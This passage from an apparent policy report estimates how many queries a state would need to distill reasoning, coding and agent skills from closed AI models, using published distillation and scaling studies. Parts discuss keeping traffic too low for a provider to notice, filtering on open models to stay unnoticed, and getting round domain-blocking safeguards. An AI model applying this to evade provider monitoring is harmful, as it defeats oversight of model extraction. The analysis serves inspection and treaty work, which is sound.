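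Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct may itself have been trained on teacher output. Nobody outside Alibaba can say how much, because the company did not release the training data. Most open models are also released without their training data, but Olmo 3 is an exception. Its midtraining data includes mathematical text rewritten by Qwen3-32B, which has about 1,200 times as many tokens as s1K. A pretrained model may therefore have learned from other models' output as well as human text, and some of the ability that small datasets bring out in recent models probably came from earlier teachers.

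### What a strong open student saves

A state that starts from a stronger open model needs fewer queries to a closed one, because it doesn't have to collect teacher data that the open model was already trained on. It also needs fewer queries for related skills, since training on one can improve another. Training on maths alone raised the score of Wu and colleagues' student on the hardest LiveCodeBench problems from 10.4% to 18.5%. But maths and competitive programming are closely related, and open models have been trained on a great deal of both. Nearly all the evidence for small datasets comes from this area, so it doesn't show that a thousand examples would be enough in a field where the student lacks the basic facts or can't do the individual steps.

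A state can test whether the student already has a skill by having it attempt relevant tasks a few hundred times, as long as the state can check the results. If the student succeeds now and then, a small dataset will probably make it much more reliable. The state could also run RL on the student's own successes and might not need the teacher at all. If the student never succeeds, a teacher is much more useful, but the state will probably need far more than a thousand examples, and perhaps a better student.

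Inspectors could run the same test on the best open models. If a model shows an ability once in a hundred attempts, a state could probably bring out that ability with too few queries for a provider to notice.

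## How much each tenfold increase in volume buys

Reasoning datasets range from a few hundred examples to a few million, so researchers usually plot a student's score against the logarithm of the dataset's size. A steady gain per tenfold increase appears on this plot as a straight line. If the curve is nearly flat after the first thousand examples, a state loses little by stopping there. If it keeps climbing, a state that wants a better student has to send the provider far more traffic.

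### From 17,000 examples to 1.2 million

Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran more than 1,000 controlled experiments for *OpenThoughts*, the largest public study of this kind. In each experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 31,600 examples and varied one step of the recipe, such as the source of the questions, the number of answers to each question or the choice of teacher. They then scaled up the best choices to 1.2 million examples to train the student OpenThinker3-7B.

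They started with a dataset of 17,000 R1 answers from January 2025, described in Bespoke Labs' *Bespoke-Stratos*. The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter student after training on each dataset in turn. The LiveCodeBench problems date from May 2023 to May 2024.

| Training set | Examples | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (student as released) | 0 | 15.0 | 8.0 | 24.6 | 36.2 |
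| Bespoke-Stratos | 17,000 | 14.3 | 12.7 | 31.8 | 27.4 |
| OpenThoughts | 114,000 | 29.3 | 25.3 | 44.1 | 38.8 |
| OpenThoughts2 | 1 million | 60.7 | 38.7 | 47.0 | 56.3 |
| OpenThoughts3, a subset | 100,000 | 54.3 | 41.0 | 51.0 | 43.7 |
| OpenThoughts3, all | 1.2 million | 69.0 | 53.3 | 53.7 | 64.5 |

Only the last two rows use the same recipe at two dataset sizes. Twelve times as much data added 12 to 15 points on the AIME exams and 21 on LiveCodeBench, but less than 3 on GPQA Diamond. On LiveCodeBench problems from June 2024 to January 2025, which were not used to choose the recipe, the final model scored just over 51%.

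The recipe for the data matters about as much as its volume. A student trained on 100,000 examples from OpenThoughts3 scored higher on AIME 2025 and GPQA Diamond than one trained on the million examples of OpenThoughts2, though it scored lower on the other two tests. On some tests, more examples didn't help at all. On the multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard specialist questions, the student scored 12.7% before training and 10.2% after training on 1.2 million examples.

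Guha and colleagues report that OpenThinker3-7B beat DeepSeek's own 7B student by 15.3 points on AIME 2025, 17.2 on the newer LiveCodeBench problems and 20.5 on GPQA Diamond. The GPQA Diamond figure is probably too high, because they measured DeepSeek's student at 33.2%, whereas DeepSeek reported 49.1%, which would cut the lead to under five points. OpenThinker3-7B also learned from more text. The traces in a sample of 12,000 examples averaged 11,600 tokens, which implies about 14 billion tokens for the whole set, three times as many as in DeepSeek's 800,000 examples.

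Larger students need less teacher output. Bespoke Labs also trained a 32B student on its 17,000 examples, and it scored 63.3% on AIME 2024 and 58.1% on GPQA Diamond. DeepSeek's 32B student, trained on 47 times as many examples, scored 66.7% and 61.1% on the same tests. The gap on AIME 2024 was much wider at 7B, where Bespoke Labs' student scored 20.0% and DeepSeek's scored 43.3%, although DeepSeek had started from a version of the student specialised in maths.

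### New questions or more answers

*Data Recipes for Reasoning Models* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2026), the later conference version, reports that OpenThoughts3 has only about 75,000 distinct questions. The teacher answered each one sixteen times. In the smaller experiments, sixteen answers to each of about 2,000 science questions gave an average score of 36.2%, while one answer to each of 31,600 questions gave 35.0%. Repeating questions therefore didn't lower the average score at that size, and it let the project expand the dataset without finding a million good problems.

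Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, found that new questions are worth more. They built seven datasets of R1 answers, from 36,000 to 2.2 million examples, and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on each until its scores stopped rising. They then fitted the average score $z$ on four maths and coding tests to the number of questions $x$ and answers per question $y$:

$$z = a\log_2 x + b\log_2 y + c$$

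The fit explained 98.9% of the variation, with $a = 4.8$ and $b = 2.6$. It used variables rescaled to the same spread, so $a$ and $b$ are in points per standard deviation, not points per doubling. Seven datasets are also very few for fitting three coefficients. But extra answers clearly helped too. Between the last two datasets, the questions stayed about the same and the number of answers to each nearly doubled, which raised the AIME 2025 score from 41.3% to 49.3%.

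Liu and colleagues also found that extra training passes can't fully make up for having less data. Their students levelled off at the fifth or sixth pass on each of the two largest datasets, and the student with more data levelled off higher. This addresses an objection to all such curves, that larger datasets might win only because developers train on them for longer. The objection rests on Kopiczko and colleagues' earlier finding that more examples don't help if the number of training updates stays fixed.

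However, RL removed much of this advantage. When Liu and colleagues applied it to students trained on two of the datasets, a 6.6-point gap on AIME 2024 shrank to 1.6 points. A state that plans to run RL anyway gains less from a large dataset than the SFT scores suggest.

### Selection against scale

Li, Emad and colleagues (2025), in *NaturalThoughts*, tested whether careful selection can replace volume. They drew on 2.8 million questions from many fields, had R1 answer a large number of them, and trained students on random subsets and on subsets chosen in various ways. Besides two familiar tests, they used MMLU-Pro, about 12,000 questions on many subjects, and SuperGPQA, about 26,500 questions from 285 graduate disciplines. These are the scores of Llama-3.1-8B after training on random subsets:

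| Examples | GPQA Diamond | MATH-500 | MMLU-Pro | SuperGPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29.0 | 49.1 | 47.7 | 21.9 |
| 1,000 | 37.1 | 57.8 | 56.6 | 27.3 |
| 10,000 | 37.6 | 61.3 | 57.8 | 28.8 |
| 100,000 | 42.5 | 67.5 | 59.8 | 31.2 |
| 500,000 | 48.3 | 72.3 | 61.9 | 31.3 |

Averaged over the four tests, the first thousand examples produced 47% of the total gain and the other 499,000 produced the rest. The student was still improving at half a million examples. These results give some support to both of the first two views.

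Choosing examples at random worked surprisingly well. A thousand random examples beat LIMO's 817 on all four tests and roughly matched a thousand from s1. At 10,000 and 100,000 examples, the best selection rule kept questions on which R1 and an ordinary Llama model gave different answers. It raised the average score by 1.2 and 1.6 points over random choice, about as much as two to three times the data would have. At 500,000 examples, the same rule did worse than random choice, but a rule that favoured traces with varied reasoning strategies still beat random choice by 1.4 points.

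The kind of question mattered far more. Llama-3.1-8B scored 72.3% on MATH-500 after training on 10,000 examples from OpenThoughts3, which is mostly maths, but needed 500,000 random examples from NaturalThoughts to reach the same score. On GPQA Diamond, by contrast, 1,000 NaturalThoughts examples produced a higher score (37.1%) than 10,000 OpenThoughts3 examples (33.9%). The two datasets had different teachers, which may explain part of the difference. Still, a state that knows which ability it wants could need far fewer examples if it asks only about that ability.

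### Fitting a line

The MATH-500 column gives four points for a simple fit:

$$\text{score} = a + b\log_{10} N$$

$N$ is the number of examples, so $\log_{10}N$ is 3, 4, 5 and 5.70. The averages are 4.42 for $\log_{10}N$ and 64.7 for the score. Least squares takes the slope $b$ as the sum of the products of the two variables' deviations from their averages, divided by the sum of the squared deviations of $\log_{10}N$:

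$$b = \frac{22.57}{4.165} = 5.4, \qquad a = 64.7 - 5.42\times 4.42 = 40.7$$

Each tenfold increase in $N$ adds 5.4 points, and the line passes within about a point of all four scores. Gaining one more point therefore requires multiplying $N$ by $10^{1/5.4}$, or about 1.53, which means adding about 530 examples to a set of 1,000, or about 53,000 to a set of 100,000.

The same calculation for the other tests and students gives these gains per tenfold increase:

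| Student | Sizes fitted | GPQA Diamond | MATH-500 | MMLU-Pro | SuperGPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,000 to 500,000 | 4.1 | 5.4 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10,000 to 500,000 | 3.8 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1,000 to 100,000 | 2.1 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 2.3 |

Most tenfold increases in volume added one to five points, and the largest student gained least on three of the four tests. With OpenThoughts3, each tenfold increase added 11 to 14 points on AIME, because the dataset concentrates on similar problems and the student started well below the maximum score.

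A trend line shouldn't combine scores from different papers. OpenThinker3-7B scored 53.7% on GPQA Diamond in Guha and colleagues' tests but 46.9% in Li, Emad and colleagues' tests, which allowed answers only half as long. That 6.8-point difference is larger than the gain from a tenfold increase in data.

### Where the line bends

If every tenfold increase in examples added the same number of points, scores would eventually pass 100%, so the gain has to shrink at some point. Llama-3.1-8B would need 86 billion examples to reach 100% on MATH-500 at a constant rate, so this limit wouldn't be noticeable at realistic dataset sizes. It shows up sooner with a better student. Qwen2.5-7B scored 83.2% on MATH-500 after 10,000 OpenThoughts3 examples and 88.1% after 100,000, a gain of 4.9 points. At that rate, it would score 93.4% at 1.2 million examples and 100% at 27 million. It actually scored 91.2%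 at 1.2 million, so the gain beyond 100,000 examples fell to 2.9 points per tenfold increase.

Part of this bend comes from how the test is scored. The first tenfold increase removed 29% of the student's remaining errors, and the next increase removed them at a rate of 24% per tenfold. The student was still removing nearly the same share of its errors, but it had fewer left, so its score rose more slowly.

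Other ceilings are more serious because they appear well below 100%:

- In *SWE-Master* (2026), a software agent's success rate rose from 6.2% to 57.8% with 60,000 training samples, but levelled off after about 48,000.
- *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) increased a dataset from 16,500 to 88,900 examples. Llama-3.1-8B improved from 71.8% to 79.7% on average, but the last two increases added only 0.3 and 0.4 points.
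- *OpenCodeReasoning-II* (2025) found that more coding solutions helped small students most, and that a 32B student may be approaching the limit of what more answers to the same kinds of problem can do.
- In *The Quest for Efficient Reasoning* (2025), Llama-3.1-8B did best on plain reasoning traces with half of the available data, and a Mistral model with a quarter. Both got worse with more.

Sun and colleagues likewise found that larger datasets generally helped, but hardly at all on the hardest maths problems. Chemistry, where students have more to learn, is an exception. In *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (2026), a student's score rose from 19.3% to 32.5% between 50,000 and 360,000 examples, or about 15 points per tenfold increase, with no sign of levelling off. The volume at which extra data stops helping depends on how much of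 the subject the student already knows, so a curve for school mathematics may be a poor guide to a specialised field.

### A scaling law for distillation

In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) looked for a general formula to predict a student's cross-entropy $L_S$, which is its average loss per token on new text (lower is better). They trained students and teachers with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens of web text. The formula's inputs are the student's size $N_S$, the number of tokens $D_S$ it trains on, and the teacher's cross-entropy $L_T$.

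$$L_S = L_T + G\cdot\left(A/N_S^{\alpha}+B/D_S^{\beta}\right)^{\gamma}$$

The factor $G$ depends on the teacher's loss and on $\rho$, which compares the teacher with the student:

$$G = L_T^{-c_0}\left(1+\rho^{1/f}\right)^{-c_1 f}, \qquad \rho = \frac{L_T}{d\,\widetilde{L}_S}$$

$\widetilde{L}_S$ is the loss the same student would reach by training on the same amount of ordinary text without a teacher. The remaining letters are positive constants that Busbridge and colleagues fitted to their experiments. The formula predicted losses to within about 1%, including for stronger models than those used in the fit.

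The bracket in the first formula describes the effect of volume. Each tenfold increase in $D_S$ shrinks $B/D_S^\beta$ by the same factor. If $\beta$ were 0.3, for example, each increase would halve it. But $A/N_S^\alpha$ stays the same for a student of fixed size, so no amount of teacher output can bring the bracket below that value.

The factor $G$ describes a "capacity gap". When the teacher improves, $L_T$ falls, which lowers the first term but raises $G$. Past a certain point the rise in $G$ outweighs the fall in the first term, and a better teacher produces a worse student. That point depends on how well the teacher and student learn, which is only partly a matter of size. The teacher's size and training data affect the student only through $L_T$.

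These results carry over only partly to a state that buys text from a provider. Busbridge and colleagues trained their student models on the teacher's full probabilities at every token, which APIs don't provide. Their students also began untrained, while a state would start with a pretrained model. Their smallest runs used a few billion tokens, hundreds of times more than s1K contains. Finally, the law predicts loss on web text, and a small change in that loss could mean a large change in AIME score or none.

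Their conclusion that ordinary training always catches up with distillation, given enough data, may even be misleading. It caught up because there was plenty of human text, but there is no comparable supply of long, self-checking solutions unless a model writes them.

The general pattern probably does carry over: returns diminish, the student sets a floor, and a teacher can be too good. Guha and colleagues found that QwQ-32B was a better teacher than R1, although R1 scored 8 points higher on GPQA Diamond and 23 points higher on an Indian engineering entrance exam. Students trained on maths questions averaged 71.6% on maths tests with QwQ as the teacher and 64.8% with R1. A capacity gap could explain this, but not why Microsoft's smaller Phi-4-reasoning-plus was the worst teacher of the three, with its students averaging 49.0%.

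### From examples kept to queries made

Three kinds of loss separate the examples on these curves from the queries a provider sees. Some requests fail or return unusable text, some answers are wrong, and the developer may choose only part of what is left. If $r$ is the share of requests that return usable text, $c$ the share of those answers that pass a correctness check and $s$ the share that the developer then selects, then

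$$\frac{\text{queries}}{\text{examples kept}} = \frac{1}{r \times c \times s}$$

s1 is the extreme case, because Muennighoff and colleagues had Gemini answer all 59,029 questions before they chose 1,000. With 51,581 usable answers, $r$ was 0.874. They made no correctness check, so $c$ was 1, and $s$ was 0.019. The result is 59 queries per example.

Almost all of that was avoidable, because the difficulty and subject filters didn't need Gemini's answers. If Muennighoff and colleagues had given up their preference for long traces and chosen the questions before sending them to Gemini, about 1,140 queries would have produced 1,000 usable answers.

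Recipes that check their answers discard fewer of them. In one of Guha and colleagues' tests, Claude 3.7 answered 10,000 coding problems and 5,800 of the answers passed. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5-mini explain known answers to 2,674 questions and retried the failures once, which gave 2,408 valid traces from 3,433 requests. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) collected 39,623 correct maths answers and 98,641 wrong ones, though it chose those numbers to match an RL run. The chemistry study ended with 360,000 examples from a source of about 3 million.

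| Recipe | Queries per example kept |
|---|---|
| s1, selection after answering | 59 |
| Chemistry, if the teacher answered the whole source | 8.3 |
| Maths answers matched to an RL run | 3.5 |
| Luo and colleagues, three answers per question | 3.0 |
| Claude 3.7 on coding problems | 1.7 |
| GPT-5-mini explaining known answers | 1.4 |
| s1, if selection had come first | 1.1 |
| OpenThoughts3, no answers discarded | 1.0 |

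A poor answer checker can add to the waste. Bespoke Labs found that the one it had inherited often failed to recognise correct maths solutions. Replacing it with a small language model raised the share of correct solutions kept from 25% to 73%, which cuts the queries needed by almost two-thirds.

Checking the teacher's answers may not be worth the extra queries. Guha and colleagues generated 63,200 answers per experiment, tried many ways of discarding half, and found that none beat keeping them all. With an earlier dataset, checking lowered a 7B student's average from 45.0% to 41.9% but raised a 32B student's from 62.1% to 64.5%, so a state training a large student would probably check.

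A reasonable planning figure is two queries per example. The figure can be as low as 1.1 if the collector picks questions in advance and keeps every usable answer, and as high as about 8 in a field where the teacher is often wrong. Collecting 100,000 examples therefore takes about 200,000 queries, and at least 110,000. Raising Llama-3.1-8B's MATH-500 score by one more point would take another 106,000 queries.

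Filtering can also create traffic to providers other than the teacher's. For s1, Claude judged two attempts at each question, which would have taken about 100,000 requests if it judged each attempt separately. For OpenThoughts3, GPT-4.1-mini answered about 3 million maths questions so that Guha and colleagues could keep the questions with the longest answers. The teacher was an open model, so no provider had to serve it. A state that wanted to stay unnoticed could filter with open models on its own chips.

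For agent work, the ratio applies to whole attempts. If a task takes 40 exchanges and the collector keeps one attempt in two, each trajectory in the training set requires 80 exchanges.

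## Coding, agent work and specialised fields

Most of the evidence that small datasets are enough comes from competition mathematics, but a state is more likely to want a model that can write software, carry out long tasks with tools or work in a technical field. The number of exchanges with the teacher needed for such skills ranges from about ten for one way of summarising legal documents to a million for repairing software.

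### Programming problems with a single answer

In a programming contest, the student model reads a problem and writes one program, which is checked against a set of tests. For *OpenCodeReasoning*, Ahmad, Narenthiran and colleagues (2025) had R1 write 736,712 Python solutions to 28,904 contest problems, about 25 each. If these solutions are as long as DeepSeek's own code examples, they contain about 5.5 billion tokens.

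The table compares four 32-billion-parameter students from the Qwen2.5 family, all trained on answers from R1. It gives their scores on 279 LiveCodeBench problems from August 2024 to February 2025.

| Training set | Examples | Easy | Medium | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bespoke-Stratos | 17,000 | 80.6 | 30.3 | 2.4 | 30.1 |
| OpenThoughts | 114,000 | 97.0 | 65.2 | 22.8 | 54.1 |
| DeepSeek's own | 800,000 | 98.5 | 68.5 | 28.5 | 58.1 |
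| OpenCodeReasoning | 737,000 | 98.2 | 76.2 | 31.5 | 61.8 |
| R1 itself | – | 98.5 | 79.8 | 37.4 | 65.6 |

The student trained on 17,000 examples came within about three points of DeepSeek's student on the AIME 2024 maths competition, but it is 28 points behind on contest programming. This is partly because the first three datasets also cover maths and science, so they contain fewer coding examples than the table suggests. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that a tiny dataset may get a student to reason, but that the best coding scores require a large one. Their student was still improving at 736,000 examples.

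However, the choice of problems explains much of that improvement. Ahmad and colleagues also added new and harder problems as they enlarged the dataset, and these brought the largest gains. In one experiment, a 14B student scored 54.1% when trained on all 445,618 solutions to one collection of problems, 47.0% when trained on the 151,251 that passed the tests, and 52.3% when trained on an equal number that failed. The failed solutions gave better results because they came from harder problems. Adding the other solutions, nearly 300,000 of them, raised the score by less than two points.

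A collector who asked only hard questions and didn't check the answers might therefore get most of the benefit from 150,000 queries, which is still about 150 times as many as s1 needed for maths.

### Repairing real repositories

A repository is the set of files that make up a software project. To fix a bug in one, an agent has to find the relevant code, reproduce the fault, edit the files and run the tests. SWE-bench measures how well agents do this, and its "Verified" version has 500 tasks that people have checked.

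*SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) built training tasks by planting bugs in 128 Python projects and keeping those that broke an existing test. Claude then tried to fix them. *SERA* (Shen, Tormoen and colleagues, 2026) used no tests. A teacher made a loosely described change to a project, wrote it up as a request, and then attempted the change again from the request alone. *SERA* kept attempts that reproduced enough lines of the original change, and found that stricter checking made very little difference. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) combined bug repair with general computer questions.

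All the students in this table have 32 billion parameters.

| Dataset | Teacher | Student | Trajectories | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-smith, small set | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-Coder | 500 | 6.8 | 28.2 |
| SWE-smith, full set | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Qwen2.5-Coder | 5,016 | 6.8 | 40.2 |
| SERA | a model from Z.ai | Qwen3 | 25,000 | 29.1 | 49.4 |
| OpenThoughts-Agent | GLM-4.7, also from Z.ai | Qwen3 | 100,000 | 29.1 | 54.0 |

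The first 500 trajectories produced nearly two-thirds of the gain that 5,016 did, although the teachers were different. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 58.2% with the same software, so the student was still well behind its teacher. The last two rows started from a better student, so their higher scores don't come from the extra data alone. SERA's student improved to 54.2% without further teacher output when Shen and colleagues let it work with 64,000 tokens at a time instead of 32,000.

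Trajectory counts also don't show how developers use the data. A successful attempt often includes commands that failed. *SWE-Lego* (2026), which has 18,000 expert trajectories, excludes those steps from the training loss so that the student doesn't learn to repeat them. Larger students also gain more from the same data. In *SWE-Dev* (2025), extra trajectories improved a 32B student more than a 7B one.

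Specialising in one project takes less data. Shen and colleagues trained a student on about 8,000 trajectories, all from the widely used web framework Django, and it matched its teacher on Django tasks. Training on twice as many trajectories from other projects was not enough to match the teacher on those tasks. They put the cost at $1,300. Yang and colleagues found a similar effect with only 700 trajectories from SymPy, a mathematics library. Their 32B student rose from 33.3% to 42.4% on SymPy tasks, but the test had only 22 tasks, so the gain is two tasks. A state that wanted help with one particular piece of software could use this method, but it would have to show the provider the code.

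### From trajectories to exchanges and tokens

SWE-smith is the best basis for estimating traffic because it also reports the discarded attempts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made 17,906 attempts at 8,686 tasks, and 36% of the attempts succeeded, which gave 6,457 trajectories. Yang and colleagues then kept at most three per task, because tasks that Claude solved repeatedly made the student worse. That left 5,016 trajectories, or one for every 3.6 attempts.

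Each step an agent takes is one exchange with the provider. On the SWE-bench tasks it solved, Claude averaged 29 steps, and Yang and colleagues' software stopped any attempt at 75. These figures give a range for the whole collection:

- If every attempt took 29 steps, there were about 520,000 exchanges.
- If every failed attempt ran to the limit, there were 6,457 × 29 + 11,449 × 75, or about 1.05 million.

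The lower figure is probably closer, since Claude rarely reached the limits on SWE-bench. Each trajectory in the training set therefore took between 104 and 209 exchanges to produce, more than the 80 in the invented example at the end of the previous section.

For tokens, suppose again that a task opens with 10,000 tokens and that each exchange adds 500 from the teacher and 500 from a tool. Over 29 exchanges the teacher writes 14,500 tokens and reads

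$$29\times 10{,}000 + 1{,}000\times(0+1+\dots+28) = 696{,}000.$$

Across 17,906 attempts, this comes to 260 million tokens written and 12.5 billion read. The trajectories that Yang and colleagues kept would contain 73 million tokens written by the teacher, about 0.6% of all tokens read and written.

Even 500 tokens per exchange may be too many. *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis* (Szot, Abnar and colleagues, 2026) collected 458,752 trajectories containing 5.9 billion tokens, of which the teacher wrote 721 million. The teacher wrote about 1,600 of the 12,900 tokens in an average trajectory, or 12%. If Claude had written the same share of its SWE-smith trajectories, the total would fall from 260 million tokens to about 85 million.

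Trajectories vary too much in length for a single trajectory-to-token conversion to fit every kind of agent work. Raoof and colleagues' longer trajectories averaged about 14,700 tokens, while Shen and colleagues say coding agents often need 32,000 or more.

### Can 78 trajectories be enough?

*LIMI* (Xiao, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) makes the boldest claim for small datasets in agent work. It reports fine-tuning GLM-4.5, a 355-billion-parameter open model, on 78 trajectories of software development and research. Four doctoral students worked through each task with GPT-5, repeating it until they succeeded. The fine-tuning raised GLM-4.5's score on AgencyBench, a test of similar work, from 45.1% to 73.5%. Training the same model on 10,000 trajectories from another collection raised its score to only 47.8%.

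The dataset has only 78 trajectories, but they are long. They average 42,400 tokens, with the longest at 152,000, and total about 3.3 million, which is 70% of the length of s1K. Collecting them also took more than 78 queries, because GPT-5 wrote several thousand task descriptions from real code changes and Xiao and colleagues used only 18 of them. The other 60 tasks came from working developers and researchers.

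The larger problem is that the test is small and may overlap with the training data. AgencyBench has only ten tasks, and one of them is to build a web version of the board game Gomoku, from a basic interface up to a strong computer opponent. Xiao and colleagues give an example of their task descriptions that asks for the same thing. If that example is from the training set, the student trained on a near-copy of at least one of the ten test tasks.

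Xiao and colleagues also tested the student on AgencyBench in the software environment they had used to collect its training data. Before training, GLM-4.5 averaged 42.1% on seven standard benchmarks in this environment and 48.7% outside it, so the unfamiliar tools seem to have lowered its scores. After training, it averaged 45.6% with the tools and about 50% without them. These small gains suggest that much of the 28-point improvement on AgencyBench came from learning particular tools and a particular kind of task.

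GLM-4.5 was also a capable agent before Xiao and colleagues trained it, because Z.ai had built it for agent work. The smaller GLM-4.5-Air improved from 17.0% to 34.3%, still below GLM-4.5's starting score. Small datasets can also make a model worse. When Xiao and colleagues trained GLM-4.5 on 260 trajectories from a third collection, its AgencyBench score fell from 45.1% to 29.2%.

So fewer than a hundred trajectories can probably adapt a strong agent to new tools, but LIMI provides little evidence that they can turn a weak model into a good agent. A state that starts with a strong open agent may need only that adaptation. SWE-smith is a better guide for a state without one. In SWE-smith, 500 trajectories brought a weak student to within about five points of its main teacher, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 33.6%. Reaching 40% required ten times as many trajectories and a stronger teacher.

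### Terminals and unfamiliar tools

Terminal-Bench 2.0 tests a wider range of agent work, with 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands, such as configuring a system, training a model or processing data. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (Pi, Lam and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3-32B's score rose from 3.4% to 27.4% after training on about 490,000 trajectories from DeepSeek-V3.2. The teacher scored 38.2%, and Claude Opus 4.5, the best model listed, scored 57.8%. Raoof and colleagues got almost the same result, 26.2%, with 100,000 trajectories.

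Training on half a million trajectories produced very uneven gains in Pi and colleagues' work. Data processing rose from 5% to 50% and software engineering from 5% to 31.7%. Some of the hardest technical work showed no measurable gain. Mathematics stayed at zero and scientific computing fell from 2.9% to zero, although a third of the training trajectories were maths problems adapted for the terminal. These two categories contain only eleven tasks, so a small improvement could have gone undetected.

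An 8B student scored 12.4% after training on all 264,207 attempts at newly written tasks, but 5.1% after training on only the 83,448 that succeeded. The smaller set also meant less training, so the comparison isn't quite fair, but the result is another reason to keep failed attempts.

Raoof and colleagues found that new tasks helped more than new attempts at old ones. Beyond 31,600 trajectories, extra attempts at the same tasks stopped helping. They then had a model reword 997 questions about Tezos, a cryptocurrency network, into more than 21,000 versions. With the reworded questions, increasing the training set from 31,600 trajectories to 100,000 raised their 32B student's score by 7.7 points on a sample of SWE-bench tasks and by 5 points on Terminal-Bench. The gain is surprising because the rewording added no new problems. Rewording costs little, and a state could do it with an open model.

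Szot and colleagues trained 849 models to find out which kind of variety in the training data helps most. Their agents worked with 64 invented applications, such as shops and messaging services, which together offered 10,472 functions. As the dataset grew, adding new applications or new starting data helped more than adding new tasks. GLM-5.2, an open model, produced the trajectories, but the variety also came from a teacher, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which wrote the applications, the instructions, the programs that check success and the databases. Since every task had its own database, Gemini probably handled more requests than there were tasks, and a count of trajectories would leave out all of those requests.

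A stronger teacher can produce a worse student for agent work. Raoof and colleagues compared five teachers, and GPT-5.3-Codex, the strongest of them on these benchmarks, produced the worst student. That student scored 21.7% on the sample of SWE-bench tasks, compared with 28.0% for the one taught by GLM-4.7 and 33.3% for the one taught by Kimi K2.5. Lambert had noticed the same problem with reasoning models. For agent work, a state might do better with a teacher it can download than with a closed model.

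RL can replace much of the teacher's output. An 8B student averaged 27.9% on seven agent benchmarks after training on 10,000 trajectories and a short RL run on 5,000 tasks, compared with 27.4% after 100,000 trajectories and no RL. The student still needed the demonstrations, because with RL alone it solved 1% of the SWE-bench sample. This supports part of the third view, that the student's own attempts matter, but the RL run used only 24 chips for about 46 hours. Even at full rated speed, that is roughly $10^{21}$ operations, a tenth of the reporting threshold in MIRI's draft treaty.

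### Law, medicine and finance

In specialised fields, the amount of teacher output needed depends largely on whether the student lacks a way of working or lacks facts. Law is the clearest example of a student lacking a way of working. In *Improving Argument Saliency Coverage in Small LLMs for Long Legal Opinion Summarization*, Elaraby, Elhady and Litman (2026) trained small Qwen3 models to summarise Canadian court opinions. They measured the share of expert-marked important arguments that each summary covered.

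| Qwen3-8B | Arguments covered |
|---|---|
| Before training | 65.8% |
| Untrained, told to plan the arguments first | 69.8% |
| After 1,000 expert-written summaries | 52.6% |
| After 1,000 summaries by GPT-5-mini | 74.1% |
| After 1,000 summaries by Qwen3-14B | 78.1% |

The two teachers covered about 74% themselves, so the student matched one and overtook the other. Across the four student sizes tested, most of the gain came from the first ten summaries. Those ten summaries total about 3,300 tokens, at about 250 words each, which is less than a single answer to a hard maths problem. Beyond 100 summaries, more data from Qwen3-14B hardly helped. With GPT-5-mini as the teacher, coverage fell between 10 and 100 summaries and had only partly recovered by 1,000.

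Ten summaries were enough for the student model in Elaraby and colleagues' study because everything that belongs in a summary is in the opinion being summarized. The student only had to learn what to select, and it didn't need to learn Canadian law, which ten summaries can't teach. Adding the teacher's reasoning to the summaries raised coverage by about one point at most. The study used one dataset and one main measure, so ten examples may not be enough for other legal tasks, and certainly not for one that requires the student to recall cases it hasn't read.

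A student can improve in a field without training on any material from it. Raoof and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on tasks from four sources: two collections of software bugs, a site for general computer questions and the questions about Tezos. Its score rose from 6.8% to 47.8% on MedAgentBench, which tests agents on simulated patient records, and from 9.3% to 44.0% on a test of financial research. It can't have learned much medicine from these tasks, so it probably learned to operate tools and complete tasks with many steps, which let it use medical and financial knowledge it already had.

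The earlier medical result also suggests that the student was not mainly learning new facts from the training questions. If each question had taught it facts it needed for the test, 1,000 questions would probably not have done almost as well as 23,000.

### Gains that carry over

The medical and financial gains are the largest spillover in these studies, but smaller ones occur within programming. Ahmad and colleagues trained a student only on Python solutions and tested it on problems from the International Olympiad in Informatics, which require C++. It scored 145.5, compared with 168.5 for a student trained on 356,000 C++ solutions and 175.5 for one trained on both, so most of the skill carried over to C++. Adding the C++ solutions did not improve Python scores, perhaps because the student had already learned the skills they demonstrate.

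Training on maths trajectories raised the overall score of Pi and colleagues' 8B student on terminal tasks from 2.5% to 5.4%, but the student solved none of the mathematics tasks among them. Working habits seem to transfer much more readily than subject knowledge.

This fits Anthropic's finding that a distilled student can improve in sensitive domains even when the exchanges contain little about them. If a provider blocked questions about those domains, a student could still learn general skills that help in them.

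### Fields where the student lacks the knowledge

Teaching facts takes more text because one fact may not help a student model infer the next, as with Tang and Yang's invented tables. The chemistry student model described earlier was still improving quickly at 360,000 examples.

A first set of teacher answers may help most on CritPt, the physics benchmark Lambert uses as an example. Open models lag far behind on it, so a closed teacher can provide better solutions than an open one, and a few hundred good solutions might help the student succeed occasionally, which RL needs to get started. But Lambert presents this as a likely use rather than a measured result.

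Thousands of programming exercises are available online, but research-level physics problems with checkable answers have to be written by physicists. A state with good physicists could have them write a few thousand problems and get answers from a frontier model with few queries. The terminal results suggest that it would have to do this, since collecting more general agent work is unlikely to teach the student physics.

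### Which skills are cheap to transfer

The table gives the main cases in the units a provider sees. The single-project row assumes 29 exchanges per attempt and one or two attempts per trajectory. All agent rows except OpenThoughts-Agent assume 500 written tokens per exchange.

| Skill | Examples kept | Exchanges | Tokens written | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising legal opinions | 10 | 10 | 3,300 | most of the possible gain |
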